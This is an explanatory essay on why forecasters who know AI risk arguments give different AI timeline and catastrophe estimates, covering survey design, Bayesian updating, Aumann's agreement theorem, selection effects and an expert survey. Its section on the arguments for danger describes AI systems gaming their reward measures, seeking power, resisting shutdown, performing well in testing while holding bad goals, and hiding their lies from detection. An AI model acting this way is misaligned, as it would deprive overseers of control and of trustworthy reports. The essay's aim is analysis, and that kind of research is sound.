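# How familiarity with AI risk arguments affects forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

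## Timelines, risk estimates and the arguments behind them

Forecasters disagree widely about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match skilled people at most cognitive work, and about how likely it is to cause a disaster as large as human extinction. A fairly small community has spent years studying a set of arguments for expecting catastrophe, while many other people, including many who build AI systems for a living, have encountered them only in passing. People who know the arguments well often give different forecasts from people who do not. The difference could come from the arguments, from the kind of person who chooses to study them, or from disagreements that more reading would not settle.

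An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as a probability by a date. An AI risk estimate is a probability that AI causes a stated disaster by a stated date. People informally call it P(doom), usually meaning the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or loss of human control. Studies differ on which outcomes they count.

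### How researchers ask for a forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half what the chance would be within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers trace the same kind of curve, but the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight and arrived at a 50% chance by 2047. Because wording can make this much difference, anyone comparing two groups of forecasters should first check that both answered the same version of the question.

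Risk questions normally ask for the probability of an outcome, either within a fixed period or with no deadline. One random subset of the same researchers gave a median of 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. A second subset, asked the same question with no deadline, also gave 5%. A third, asked about extinction through human inability to control AI, gave 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third figure should not exceed the second. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result shows how rough these numbers are. The means ranged from 14% to 19%, well above the medians, because a minority gave very high answers.

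Differences in how studies define artificial general intelligence (AGI) shift the forecast dates even further. The term broadly means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work, but each study sets its own threshold. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research, 2026) gives the detailed definition used in spring 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

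| Term and source | What AI must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research, experts) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
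| AGI on Metaculus, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | The site's own criteria, easier than many definitions | About 2033 |

The top two rows come from one survey and describe nearly the same event, yet their dates are 69 years apart. The 2050 in the third row is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, assuming this happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. A forecaster with exactly those views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would place the 50% date some years later.

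Other forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the year a capability first exists, the year it is widely deployed, and the year society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

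### The arguments for danger

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has many versions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of the most careful, presents a chain of six premises and assigns a probability to each. These arguments depend mainly on four ideas.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Developers cannot specify human values precisely, so they reward something measurable instead, and a system can score well on that measure without doing what they want. Researchers once rewarded a simulated robot for the height of a red block's top, hoping that it would stack the block on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red block on its end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Carlsmith stresses that such systems fail competently, like a missile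 that homes in on the wrong target rather than a power plant that breaks down.

Instrumental convergence explains why a wrong goal might be dangerous rather than just annoying. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal intact, and acquires money, computing power and influence. An agent that plans well will notice this. Simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in teams learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps around them, although they were not directly rewarded for it.

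Carlsmith also argues that developers will have incentives to deploy unsafe systems. He worries about systems that perform well in testing but have bad goals. A system with bad goals and enough foresight would have reason to perform well, since nobody would knowingly release one that was plainly useless or disobedient. Its owner gets the profit or the military advantage while the rest of the world shares the risk, and rivals who hold back fall behind. As more companies and states become able to build such systems, the chance grows that at least one of them is careless. He concedes that drug companies also compete hard, and that regulation and liability have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

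The last consideration is whether people can correct AI systems that misbehave. They can switch off a weak system, but a more capable one is better at predicting which misbehaviour they will catch, so there may be fewer visible warnings as the danger grows. Repairs can also mislead developers, because penalising lying may produce a system that avoids only the lies they can detect. Carlsmith thinks people's efforts to correct AI systems may well be enough, but that this isn't guaranteed.

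Critics who know the instrumental convergence argument well have disputed several parts of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals but denies that much follows. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. An argument for catastrophe must show that AI agents would pursue power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity. He considers examples like the block-stacking one far too weak to show this, and he notes that current language models understand why such shortcuts are wrong. The worry, however, is that an AI could understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, since one often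 cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people most.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing the risk of losing control of AI as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers have evidence on component abilities, such as resisting shutdown and self-replication, but current systems still cannot fully escape human control. With so little direct evidence, a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on which arguments they have encountered and how they judged them.

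### The arguments for an early date

People who present the case for danger usually bring a second set of arguments with it, about timing.

One argument about timelines is based on growth in computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that developers of leading models have increased the computation they use for training roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, it grows about 3,000-fold in five years. Scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed in trained models, link each tenfold increase in computation to a predictable gain on technical measures. To turn these trends into a date, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much computation advanced AI would require. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, based hers on the computing capacity of the human brain and arrived at a median of about 2050. Later analysts who put newer trends into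 such models got about 2030. However, estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the assumptions shift the forecast by decades.

Others extrapolate from benchmarks, which are standard tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) puts this length at 30 minutes for 80% success, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI systems would complete projects of several hours in 2027 or 2028. Forecasting Research reports that by May 2026 METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the simple extrapolation was too slow. It may still overstate how well AI would do at real work, which involves missing information and changing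 demands that the test tasks leave out.

The third argument is that AI will speed up AI research, because better systems will do more of the research and so produce better systems sooner. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of recent progress would happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20% and skilled generalists at 8%. The doubters have good reasons, since large experiments take time whoever designs them, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new method has helped.

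### How timing enters risk

Computing trends and benchmark scores are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but not about whether its goals will be good. Arguments about alignment, instrumental convergence, deployment and correction concern how bad the outcome would be, and they apply whether powerful AI arrives in 2035 or 2135. Carlsmith remarks that his main arguments don't depend on a particular date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts Carlsmith's premises by subject, with timelines as one heading alongside misalignment, power-seeking and the consequences. Faster AI research affects both timelines and risk, because it brings the date forward and shortens the time between the first alarming incident and the arrival of systems too capable to correct.

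Most risk questions carry a deadline, and the deadline ties the two subjects together:

risk by 2100 = chance that advanced AI arrives before 2100 × chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does

Later arrival lowers the first factor. It also lowers the second, because it leaves fewer years before 2100 for harm to occur and gives people longer to take precautions. They may not use that time, though, and Carlsmith gives the example of climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

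His own numbers show how much timing can affect estimated risk. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% (he later raised this to more than 10%), and the chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by then at 65%. If he had been certain they would be feasible, his risk estimate would have been about 8%. To lower it from 5% to 0.5% by changing only the timing, he would have had to put the chance of feasibility by 2070 at 6.5%, and he calls anything under 10% "weirdly confident". A disagreement about dates can easily halve a risk estimate, but when two people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, they almost certainly disagree about the danger as well.

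Surveys of AI researchers show the same pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. Those questions had no deadline, so a shorter timeline could have raised the answers only by leaving less time for precautions, and the medians show no such effect.

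Even so, the same people often give early dates and high risk estimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Only 38% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more. These views don't have to go together, since someone can expect AGI in 2030 and think it will be easy to control.

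### The forecasters and what they know

Four groups recur in the research. One is AI researchers, who know how the systems work and how fast the field has moved. But, as Grace and colleagues say of their respondents, they have no special skill in forecasting, and many have had little exposure to the risk arguments.

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under control, so they know the arguments about AI risk best. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with a list of concepts from 0 to 4. The safety researchers rated their familiarity with machine learning somewhat lower than the other experts rated theirs. This is weak evidence, because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample and most of them came through a single fellowship.

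Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that one way to qualify is through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are practised at weighing evidence and estimating probabilities, but they can qualify without knowing about AI or the arguments for its dangers. No one has shown that skill at forecasting questions that resolve within months carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

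Most of what the public knows about AI risk comes from news and films. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the AI researchers asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The label "expert" on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as computer scientists, and some of them may know the risk arguments no better than a superforecaster does.

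Familiarity here means how well a forecaster knows the AI risk arguments. A person can know them thoroughly and reject them, as Thorstad does. People can also accept a conclusion without knowing the literature behind it. For example, about half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, although most had at best heard of the term "instrumental convergence".

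Technical skill is also separate from familiarity with AI risk arguments, since someone can train large models for years without reading about what they might do if their goals were wrong. Neither kind of knowledge makes someone a good forecaster. Forecasting Research's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions.

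## How missing background differs from genuine disagreement

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both start out thinking there is a 2% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Ana spends a year studying the arguments and ends up at 20%. Ben has not read them and stays at 2%. If Ben would also go to about 20% after learning what Ana learned, the gap comes from missing background. If he would still stay near 2%, they genuinely disagree. Someone who knows only the two estimates, and that Ana has read more, cannot tell which it is.

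### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

Bayesian probability theory makes the difference precise. A forecaster's prior is her probability before considering some evidence, and her posterior is her probability afterwards. The calculation is easiest in odds, where 2% is 1 to 49. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe were coming, divided by its probability if the catastrophe were not.

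posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1 to 49. Ana rates the arguments at a likelihood ratio of 12, so her odds become 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%. If Ben only lacked background, he will also rate the arguments at 12 when he hears them and reach 20%. If he understands every step but rates them at 1.2, his odds become 1.2 to 49, a probability of about 2.4%.

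Ben could also end up in between. At a likelihood ratio of 4 he would reach 7.5%, so missing background would explain part of the original gap and genuine disagreement the rest. The size of each part depends on the scale. He would have closed about 31% of the gap in percentage points, but 56% of it in log odds, the scale on which likelihood ratios add up.

People can also disagree because they started with different estimates. If Ben had started at 0.2% and fully accepted Ana's ratio of 12, he would have finished at 2.3%, almost exactly where he finishes if he starts at 2% and finds the arguments weak. A researcher who measures only final estimates could not tell these two cases apart.

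Arguments fit this scheme less neatly than observations do. An ideal Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, so an argument built on familiar facts would teach her nothing. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) points to extensions of Bayesian theory that cover people who do not know all logical truths. For such people, one can think of an argument's likelihood ratio as how much more often they would meet an argument this good if its conclusion were true than if it were false. This ratio is hard to estimate, and two careful readers can reach quite different answers.

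### The same distinction for dates

Forecasters who estimate when AGI will arrive often have more than one model of how progress works. In a fast model, computing power keeps growing and AI speeds up its own development, and the chance of AGI by 2040 is 60%. In a slow model, long experiments or missing ideas hold progress back, and the chance is 10%. If w is the weight a forecaster gives to the fast model, then:

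P(AGI by 2040) = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 10%

With a weight of 0.2 the forecast is 20%, and with a weight of 0.7 it is 45%. Bayes' rule applies to the weight as well, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.7 (from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 7 to 3) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9. A forecaster may give a weight of 0.2 because she has never seen the data on computing growth, and she will change it when someone shows her the data. Another forecaster who knows the data well and expects the trend to stall will stay at 0.2.

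The same 25-point gap can also arise when two forecasters give the models equal weight but disagree about the fast one. If one forecaster puts AGI by 2040 at 30% under that model and the other puts it at 80%, their overall forecasts are again 20% and 45%. Evidence that favours the fast model would then widen the gap.

### Aumann's theorem

Ben can learn that Ana has studied the arguments and now estimates 20%, even if he hasn't read them himself. A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) implies that, under certain conditions, this should be enough for them to reach the same estimate. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

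The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Ana's private information rules out some of these situations, but her estimate must be 20% in every situation in the set, or it would not be common knowledge. So if she knew only that the true situation was in the set, her estimate would be an average of 20%s, which is 20%. By the same reasoning, Ben's would be 2%. But two people with the same prior who knew only that fact would have to give the same estimate, so Ana's and Ben's estimates cannot differ.

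Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If instead each had tossed the coin four times, and one had seen three heads and the other only one, their first estimates would again be 2/3 and 1/3. Neither could tell how many tosses the other's estimate was based on, so they might have to exchange revised estimates several times, but they would still end up agreeing.

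Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits of information to very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other, however much each of them knows. If Ana and Ben met the theorem's conditions, Ben could catch up by talking to Ana, without doing any reading.

Cowen and Hanson explain that the estimates in a rational exchange should follow a random walk. After Ana gives her number, she should be unable to predict whether Ben's next one will be higher or lower than hers. But in real arguments about AI risk, anyone who has followed the debate can predict that the skeptic will reply with a lower number.

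People may disagree because they do not share a prior. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He concedes that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree strongly. Hanson defends something close to Harsanyi's view in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, arguing that a prior has to come from somewhere and that a person's beliefs about where it came from limit which priors they can rationally hold. If Ben learned that he doubts dramatic predictions only because his parents did, he would have to ask why that makes his prior better than Ana's.

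People may also not trust each other's reasoning. Aumann suggests that they suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson attribute disagreement to people's prior belief that they reason better than others, and cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague.

Even a shared prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that the shared prior is common knowledge and that both people update by Bayes' rule. He constructs examples in which weakening any one of the four lets two people with the same prior, and with common knowledge of each other's estimates, keep disagreeing. Other theorists use more realistic assumptions than perfect reasoning. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), for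 instance, derives agreement from calibration, which roughly means that things a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Researchers can check the calibration of forecasts about benchmark scores, but not of forecasts about human extinction.

In *Ingroup Deference*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that missing background cannot fully explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, still publicly disagree about AI risk. Yudkowsky's supporters sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg's doubts because he has not engaged with the arguments. But if the two shared a prior and trusted each other's reasoning, Zuckerberg would have revised his view on hearing Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky would have revised his on hearing that Zuckerberg was still unconvinced, and their disagreement would not have persisted.

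Differences in information can still account for much of the disagreement, as a numerical example of Trammell's shows. Half of a population starts at 1/3 on some claim and the other half at 1/2. One member does research that has a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall and an 80% chance of showing nothing. She then announces an estimate of 1/2. Her listeners cannot tell whether she started at 1/3 and found something or started at 1/2 and found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. A listener who started at 1/3 should therefore rise only to about 35%, but should rise to 50% if he knows that she also started at 1/3. Similarly, if Ben does not know whether Ana was always inclined to worry, he may reasonably give her conclusion little weight, even if she has learned something that would change his mind.

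### Arguments chosen by one side

Ben might read the arguments himself. Much of what he finds will come from people who are already worried, and he has good reason to take that into account.

Suppose ten independent considerations bear on whether catastrophe is coming. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards danger if it is, and a 40% chance if it is not. If three considerations drawn at random all pointed towards danger, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.4. But an advocate who searches all ten for three that point towards danger will succeed 99% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 83% of the time if it is not, so her success has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Ben could therefore follow every argument, find no mistakes, and still be right to stop at 2.4%.

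This discount has limits. If the advocate can produce seven alarming considerations out of ten, the ratio rises to about 7, because finding that many would be unusual in a safe world. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* argues more generally that even a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case for many false claims. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes. He compares the problem to a trial, where prosecution and defence between them have a motive to bring out all the evidence. He thinks two opposed advocates are almost as useful as one curious investigator, although real questions often have more than two sides.

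A reader who discounts in this way seems to genuinely disagree, because he has heard the arguments and has not changed his mind. But he may still lack other background, namely the best objections and how well the arguments hold up against them. Learning these might raise or lower his ratio of 1.2.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it correctly, taking into account their ability, evidence, time spent and bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes the main positions on what people should do when a peer reaches a different conclusion.

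Defenders of the equal weight view think a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. In David Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one concludes that each person owes $43 while the other concludes $45. Christensen argues that each friend should have about equal confidence in the two answers. Neither may dismiss the other for getting the sum wrong, since they disagree about who did. If Ana and Ben treated each other this way, they would both move to about 11%, or to 6.6% if they averaged their log odds.

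Defenders of the steadfast view think a person can reasonably keep her view when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen suggests that she may have an insight she cannot put into words, but her opponent may have one too. Others argue that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, so a peer's different answer is not a sign that anyone has made a mistake. If they are right, Ana and Ben could read everything and still reasonably disagree, and further study need not bring them to agree. If the evidence supports only one conclusion, at least one of them has misjudged it.

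Thomas Kelly takes a middle position in which both a peer's opinion and the original evidence count. In his example, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. If they compare notes and settle on 80%, he does not think their agreement makes the new estimate reasonable. This is a fair worry about any close-knit group that discusses AI risk mostly among its own members, including groups of skeptics. Kelly's critics reply that a peer's opinion is evidence even when it misleads, so the two people may have responded sensibly to the evidence they had.

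With AI risk, it is seldom clear that the two sides are peers. Ana has read more, while Ben, if he is a superforecaster, has a better record of accuracy on other questions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things that someone who knows less than either of them can use to decide whom to trust: how well each argues, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. But nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, and agreement among experts is weaker evidence if people who were not convinced tended to leave the field.

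### When reading changes nobody

Trammell describes how that could happen in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on the forum LessWrong. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find the arguments convincing look further, and most of the others drop out. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

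Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers find the argument for catastrophe convincing when they first hear it. Half of those 200 go on to read the literature, as do 5% of the other 800, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Read on | Did not read on |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced at first hearing | 100 | 100 |
| Not convinced | 40 | 760 |
| Share convinced | 71% | 12% |

In a survey of these researchers, the well-read would be six times as likely as the rest to be convinced, even though reading changed no one's mind. Had all 1,000 read the literature, 20% would still be convinced. Reading could even appear to persuade people when it actually dissuades them. If it had talked 20 of the 100 convinced readers out of their view, 57% of the well-read would still be convinced, a far higher share than among the rest. The same could happen with timelines, since someone who expects AGI within ten years has more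 reason to study it than someone who expects it in a hundred.

Long arguments make the effect stronger. If an argument has six steps and each one persuades 80% of the people who reach it, only 26% accept all six. Each critic's objection will look idiosyncratic to that 26%, because most people who reached the disputed step accepted it, even though the argument failed to persuade about three-quarters of the people who started it.

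Raemon, a LessWrong user, disagreed that this leaves readers with so little to go on. He replied to Noosphere89 that he had become more worried over about four years, partly from reading critics who often did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence for an argument but thought the total evidence was still small because of selection. We would also expect poor criticism if capable doubters lose interest early and leave the debate to others.

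Trammell thinks selection explains more of effective altruists' views on existential risk than of their views on economic growth from AI. Concern about AI is common in this community, and he thinks many members were worried about existential risk before much research existed, while later arrivals tended to stay if they found the worry plausible. He therefore gives the community's risk estimates only slightly more weight than other people's. He gives significantly more weight to its views on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he believes more of its members started with ordinary expectations and changed them through research. This is one insider's impression, but it illustrates how selection could distort risk estimates more than forecasts of AI progress.

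### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can use four kinds of test to find out why the well-read and the less well-read give different forecasts.

| Test | Result if background was missing | Result if disagreement is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: give people the arguments and compare their forecasts before and after | Forecasts move towards those of the well-read | Forecasts barely move |
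| Restatement: ask each side to set out the other's case | One side cannot do it, and moves once it can | Both can do it, and the gap remains |
| Conditional forecasts: ask for estimates assuming that some event happens | Once both sides know the same facts, their answers come together | The answers stay apart, or both sides still disagree about how likely the event is |
| Later accuracy: compare forecasts with what happened | People who knew more did better, and others improve when they learn it | One side did better although both knew the same things |

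The most direct test is to have people read the arguments and see whether their forecasts change. Randomly assigning who reads them avoids the selection bias that volunteers would introduce. A small shift is hard to interpret, because half an hour of reading cannot replace a year of study and readers may discount a one-sided text. A large shift is also inconclusive, because people persuaded by a text may change their minds again when they hear the reply. A good study therefore includes the strongest objections and asks for forecasts again some weeks later.

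The restatement test checks whether people have understood what they read. Ben passes if Ana agrees that he has put her case as well as she would. Organisers used a version of this test in a later eight-week debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters. If both sides pass and remain far apart, missing arguments are unlikely to explain the gap, although one side may know facts or have had experiences that never came up.

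Conditional forecasts help locate a disagreement. Suppose Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%, but they agree that it will happen only if AI systems first escape human control in a serious incident. They might both put the risk at 25% if such an incident occurs, while Ana thinks an incident is 80% likely and Ben 8%. Their crux is then whether the incident will occur, and if it does, they will agree. Alternatively, both might think an incident is 50% likely, with Ana putting the risk after it at 40% and Ben at 4%. In that case, the incident could happen and their forecasts would still differ by a factor of ten. Value-of-information measures extend this reasoning by estimating how much the answer to a question would be expected to change a forecast.

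Later accuracy is the only one of the four that shows who was right, but it gives less evidence of why. A forecaster who knew the computing trends and one who was inclined to expect fast progress would both have done well in a period when AI advanced quickly. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of what each forecaster knew at the time. The test also works much better for timelines than for risk. Forecasts about next year's AI systems can be checked next year, but the results help far more in deciding how much weight to give the fast model than in judging the danger.

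## Surveys of how well AI researchers know the risk arguments

Researchers can ask people how well they know the risk arguments and what they expect from AI, then check whether the answers are correlated. A correlation would not show that the arguments changed anyone's mind. But if skeptics knew the arguments as well as worried people do, unfamiliarity could hardly explain why the two groups disagree.

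### What researchers have heard of

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others were mainly PhD students and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, which funded the study. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well").

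The safety concepts ranged from widely known to obscure. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Safety concept | Never or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|---|
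| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the paper's results 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. At least 37% knew something about it, and an unknown number of the other 63% had heard the name. The abstract therefore understates how familiar AI researchers reported being with the concept.

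The ratings also measure vocabulary more directly than understanding. About 43% of respondents had either never heard of empirical risk minimisation or only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Most people who train models do some version of this, so many respondents probably use the idea without recognising its name. Similarly, a researcher may have come across the argument that an AI would resist being switched off without seeing the term "instrumental convergence".

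### Nine statements about AI

For the next part, Field reviewed 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, and turned the nine most common objections into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
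|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
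| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers correlated in two clusters, which Field treats as distinct worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will lack goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect self-preservation drives and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field found that those who saw AI as a controllable tool knew less of the safety literature.

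"Worldviews" may be too strong a word. People who think the risks are overstated will be less inclined to think researchers should be concerned about them, so the two clusters could be opposite ends of one scale of concern. The clusters also overlap. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views by taking the risks seriously but thinking public discussion exaggerates them.

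Safety researchers' and academics' average answers differed by only 0.36 points on self-preservation drives, the statement closest to instrumental convergence, but by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system. If academics were relaxed about AI risk mainly because they had not heard of instrumental convergence, we would expect a wider gap on the first statement. They seem instead to half accept that AI systems will have self-preservation drives, but to be more confident than safety researchers that someone will be able to stop those systems.

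### How strong the link is

Respondents who rated themselves more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, so equally familiar respondents disagreed almost as much as the whole sample did. With roughly 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.41.

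Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of the others. The gap was smaller for the claim that future AIs will be tools without their own goals. 29% of respondents familiar with instrumental convergence agreed with it, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

A few people could account for much of this difference. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. If so, none of them agreed with the off-switch statement, because their average rating for it was 1.29 and a single 4 would have raised that to at least 1.43. The 15% and 41% are consistent with 3 of 20 people and 27 of 66. If all seven safety researchers were among the 20, then 3 of the other 13 agreed, which is 23%. Chance could easily produce the gap between 23% and 41%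 with a group of 13.

The same seven safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 correlation. They might have averaged 3.5 on familiarity with instrumental convergence while the other 79 people averaged 1.1, which fits the overall distribution of ratings. In that case, given the safety researchers' average of 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, the correlation across all 86 people would be about −0.2 even if familiarity had nothing to do with how the other 79 rated that statement. There may still be a link among those 79, and recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether there is one.

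### What the answers imply about dates

Field did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the evidence on timing is indirect. The best evidence is how respondents rated the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. These ratings reflect judgements about priorities as well as forecasts, since someone who expects AGI in 2060 may think the work should start now, while someone who expects it in 2040 may think there is plenty of time.

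Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI (3.57, against 2.40 for academics). Someone who believes this has one less reason to expect a long delay, since AGI would not require a fundamentally new approach, but the belief does not imply a particular date. People in industry, who often work closely with commercial systems, were the most doubtful at 2.29, so the difference does not seem to come from practical experience with AI.

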